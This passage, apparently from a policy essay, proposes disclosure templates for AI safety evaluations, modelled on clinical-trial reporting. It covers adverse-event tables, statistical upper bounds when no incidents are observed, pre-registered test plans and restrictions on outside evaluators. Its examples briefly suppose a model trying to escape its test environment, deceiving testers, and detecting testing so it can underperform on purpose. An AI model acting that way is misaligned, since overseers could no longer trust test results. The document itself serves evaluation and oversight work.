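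The two incidents belong in the table even if the engineers conclude that the model contacted outside computers only because somebody had misconfigured the firewall. The Code of Federal Regulations defines an adverse event without regard to its cause, and the same rule here would stop a developer from omitting incidents because it can explain them.

The engineers' explanation may be more useful than one in a drug trial, because most AI tests have no equivalent of a placebo group. Testers can also correct the firewall and run the task again, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. If the model never contacts outside computers after the correction, the engineers have evidence for their explanation. The template should give them space to report that evidence, as long as the incidents stay in the count.

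### Why 5 percent is too high for severe acts

A 5 percent threshold suits common, mild side effects. If a blood-pressure drug gives 4 percent of patients a mild headache, omitting this from the table does limited harm, since patients will notice the headache and can stop taking the pill. The same threshold would hide far too much if applied to severe acts by an AI model. In 480 runs, a model could try to escape from its test environment 24 times, or 5 percent of the time, without the developer having to report it.

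A released model may also perform many more tasks than it did in testing. If it does something severe in one task out of 1,000, and customers give it 100,000 similar tasks, it will do so about 100 times, and a single one of those could cause a disaster.

Even a table without a cut-off can reassure readers too much, because a rare act may not occur during testing at all. Readers can calculate how much a clean record excludes. If the true rate of an act is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

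(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades to interpret trials in which nobody had a particular side effect.

| Runs with no incident | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---:|---:|
| 60 | 4.9% (about 1 in 20) |
| 299 | 1.0% (1 in 100) |
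| 480 | 0.6% (about 1 in 160) |
| 2,995 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |

The developer found no deception in the 60 transcripts that people read. That result cannot exclude a rate near 5%, at which the model would have planned to deceive the testers in about 24 of the 480 runs. To exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, people would have to read about 3,000 transcripts and find no deception. A developer could print the upper bound on the rate next to every zero, so readers don't take "none observed" to mean "never happens".

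Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers, and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur, who works at the research arm of a security company, does not conclude that such tests are worthless. Excluding a harm rate of 1% takes only 299 prompts, so a public benchmark with 520 is large enough, but it is much weaker for rarer harms. Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to produce a certain harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. After 520 prompts without harm, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

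Testing more skilfully can help more than running more tests. In another of Kaur's illustrations, a team of testers can provoke harm from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails once, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 50% to 10%. If dangerous models cause harm on 1 in 1,000 ordinary prompts and acceptable ones on 1 in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 prompts without harm to get the same evidence. But if the team could also provoke harm from 90% of acceptable models, its failure would leave the probability at 50%. Readers therefore can't interpret a failed attack from a summary that gives the attack's success rate on dangerous models but not on acceptable ones.

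The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Ten runs against one target may provide little more evidence than a single run. Kaur notes that a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, in which case 3,000 clean runs could provide very little evidence.

### A dated plan that can change

All these fields depend on readers knowing what the developer decided before it saw the results. Scientists in several disciplines address this with pre-registration, filing a dated plan before they collect data. An AI developer could go further than the Final Rule requires of sponsors by filing its whole plan before the first run that counts toward the results.

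Several groups have proposed pre-registering AI evaluations. NIST, a US government agency, took comments on its draft voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, until 31 March 2026. According to Manifund, the draft compares documenting criteria in advance to pre-registration. An undated forum post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, suggests linking a register to a journal that would guarantee publication whatever the results. That would address the risk that a developer runs a test and never mentions it, which none of the tables can remove.

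The most detailed proposal is *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, a team that includes two people at the European Commission's AI Office. It divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and conclusions. After the planning phase, testers file the plan in a time-stamped repository. They can make it public or share it only with a trusted outside body. At the end, they file a report that explains every departure from the plan. The paper illustrates the method with five existing studies and one hypothetical one, but these examples do not show whether it reduces selective reporting in practice.

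Developers can change a pre-registered test plan, as they may need to within days if a tool breaks or the testers find that the model misunderstood the instructions. Carro and colleagues suggest keeping successive versions so that readers can see what changed. They also recommend deciding in advance which tests will track progress during development and which will judge the final model. Testers can then adjust their prompts on the development tests and freeze the plan just before the runs that count. Pre-registration need not cause a long delay. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has said that it uses pre-registration to speed up its work.

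A good log also records whether the testers had seen any results when they made a change, which ClinicalTrials.gov does not require. For example, in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of a language model tuned for questions about longevity, the researchers kept a log in which they could add entries but never edit old ones. Each entry gave its date, the reason, the rule it applied and whether they had seen the outputs concerned.

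The log made one mistake visible but did not prevent it. The researchers had promised to commit digital fingerprints of their test prompts before the first call to the model in one stage of the study. Instead, they recorded the fingerprints for each evaluation just before running it, and said this did not change any rule. An independent reviewer correctly classified it as a deviation from the plan.

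The network developer's entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan lodged | 2 March, with a government AI institute |
| Counted runs | 4 to 9 March |
| Change to plan | 5 March: replaced a faulty network scanner |
| Results seen before the change | Yes, 110 runs |
| Redaction | Three pages describing targets 7 to 9, withheld to avoid helping attackers; the institute has read them |
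| Model released | 12 March |

The log gives the number of runs before the change, so the developer can report separate success rates for those 110 runs and the remaining 370. If the model did much worse with the new scanner, readers would know to ask why. The dates also show that the developer had three days to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues recommend disclosing this interval, since a team with only a few hours may not have interpreted the results properly.

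A developer can prove it wrote a plan early without revealing the contents. The tool on Manifund puts nine items, including the threshold, into a file and calculates a fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file. An independent service then stamps the fingerprint with the time. This shows that the file existed on that date, but not that it was the only one. A developer could stamp 20 files with different thresholds and later reveal only the most convenient. It could also stamp the file after secretly completing the runs, since the tool does not yet link a plan to evidence from the run. Filing a single numbered plan with an outside institute would prevent developers from choosing among several plans and make it riskier to submit one after the runs.

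An outside institute could also handle results too hazardous to publish. A full description of a biological test might help someone make a weapon, and published questions can end up in later models' training data. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that national AI safety institutes keep plans for uplift studies in restricted-access repositories and review the methods before data collection starts. The public summary would still show where something is missing. One of STREAM's sample redactions replaces the hidden text with a note that it contained four steps of a laboratory protocol, or about 600 words.

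Most of the template contains nothing hazardous. The number of excluded runs, for example, does not help anyone build a weapon or attack a network. If a score is too sensitive to publish, the developer can enter "withheld" in that cell, and the institute can state whether the score crossed the threshold. The row should stay in the table so that readers know the test was run.

### Restrictions on outside evaluators

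An outside evaluator can correct a misleading summary only if it knows the facts and is free to publish them. The ClinicalTrials.gov field for agreements with investigators covers only publication, and its options are too broad. A developer's form should offer more specific ones: no restriction, a delay of a stated number of days, a right to require changes, a veto, or a complete ban. It should also require the developer to state what the evaluator could see.

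| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | One security firm, paid by the developer |
| Restriction on publication | Delay of up to 30 days |
| Developer can require changes | No |
| Access to the model | Same version and safeguards as in the developer's test |
| Access to transcripts | The 441 completed runs |

The publication terms are fairly generous, because the developer can delay the firm's report but cannot alter it. The last entry is more worrying, because the firm never saw the 39 excluded runs. It could confirm the 63 successes but could not tell whether the developer had good reasons for the exclusions. A summary that said only "an independent firm verified our results" would be accurate, but it would leave out that nobody outside the company had checked the runs that could change the verdict.
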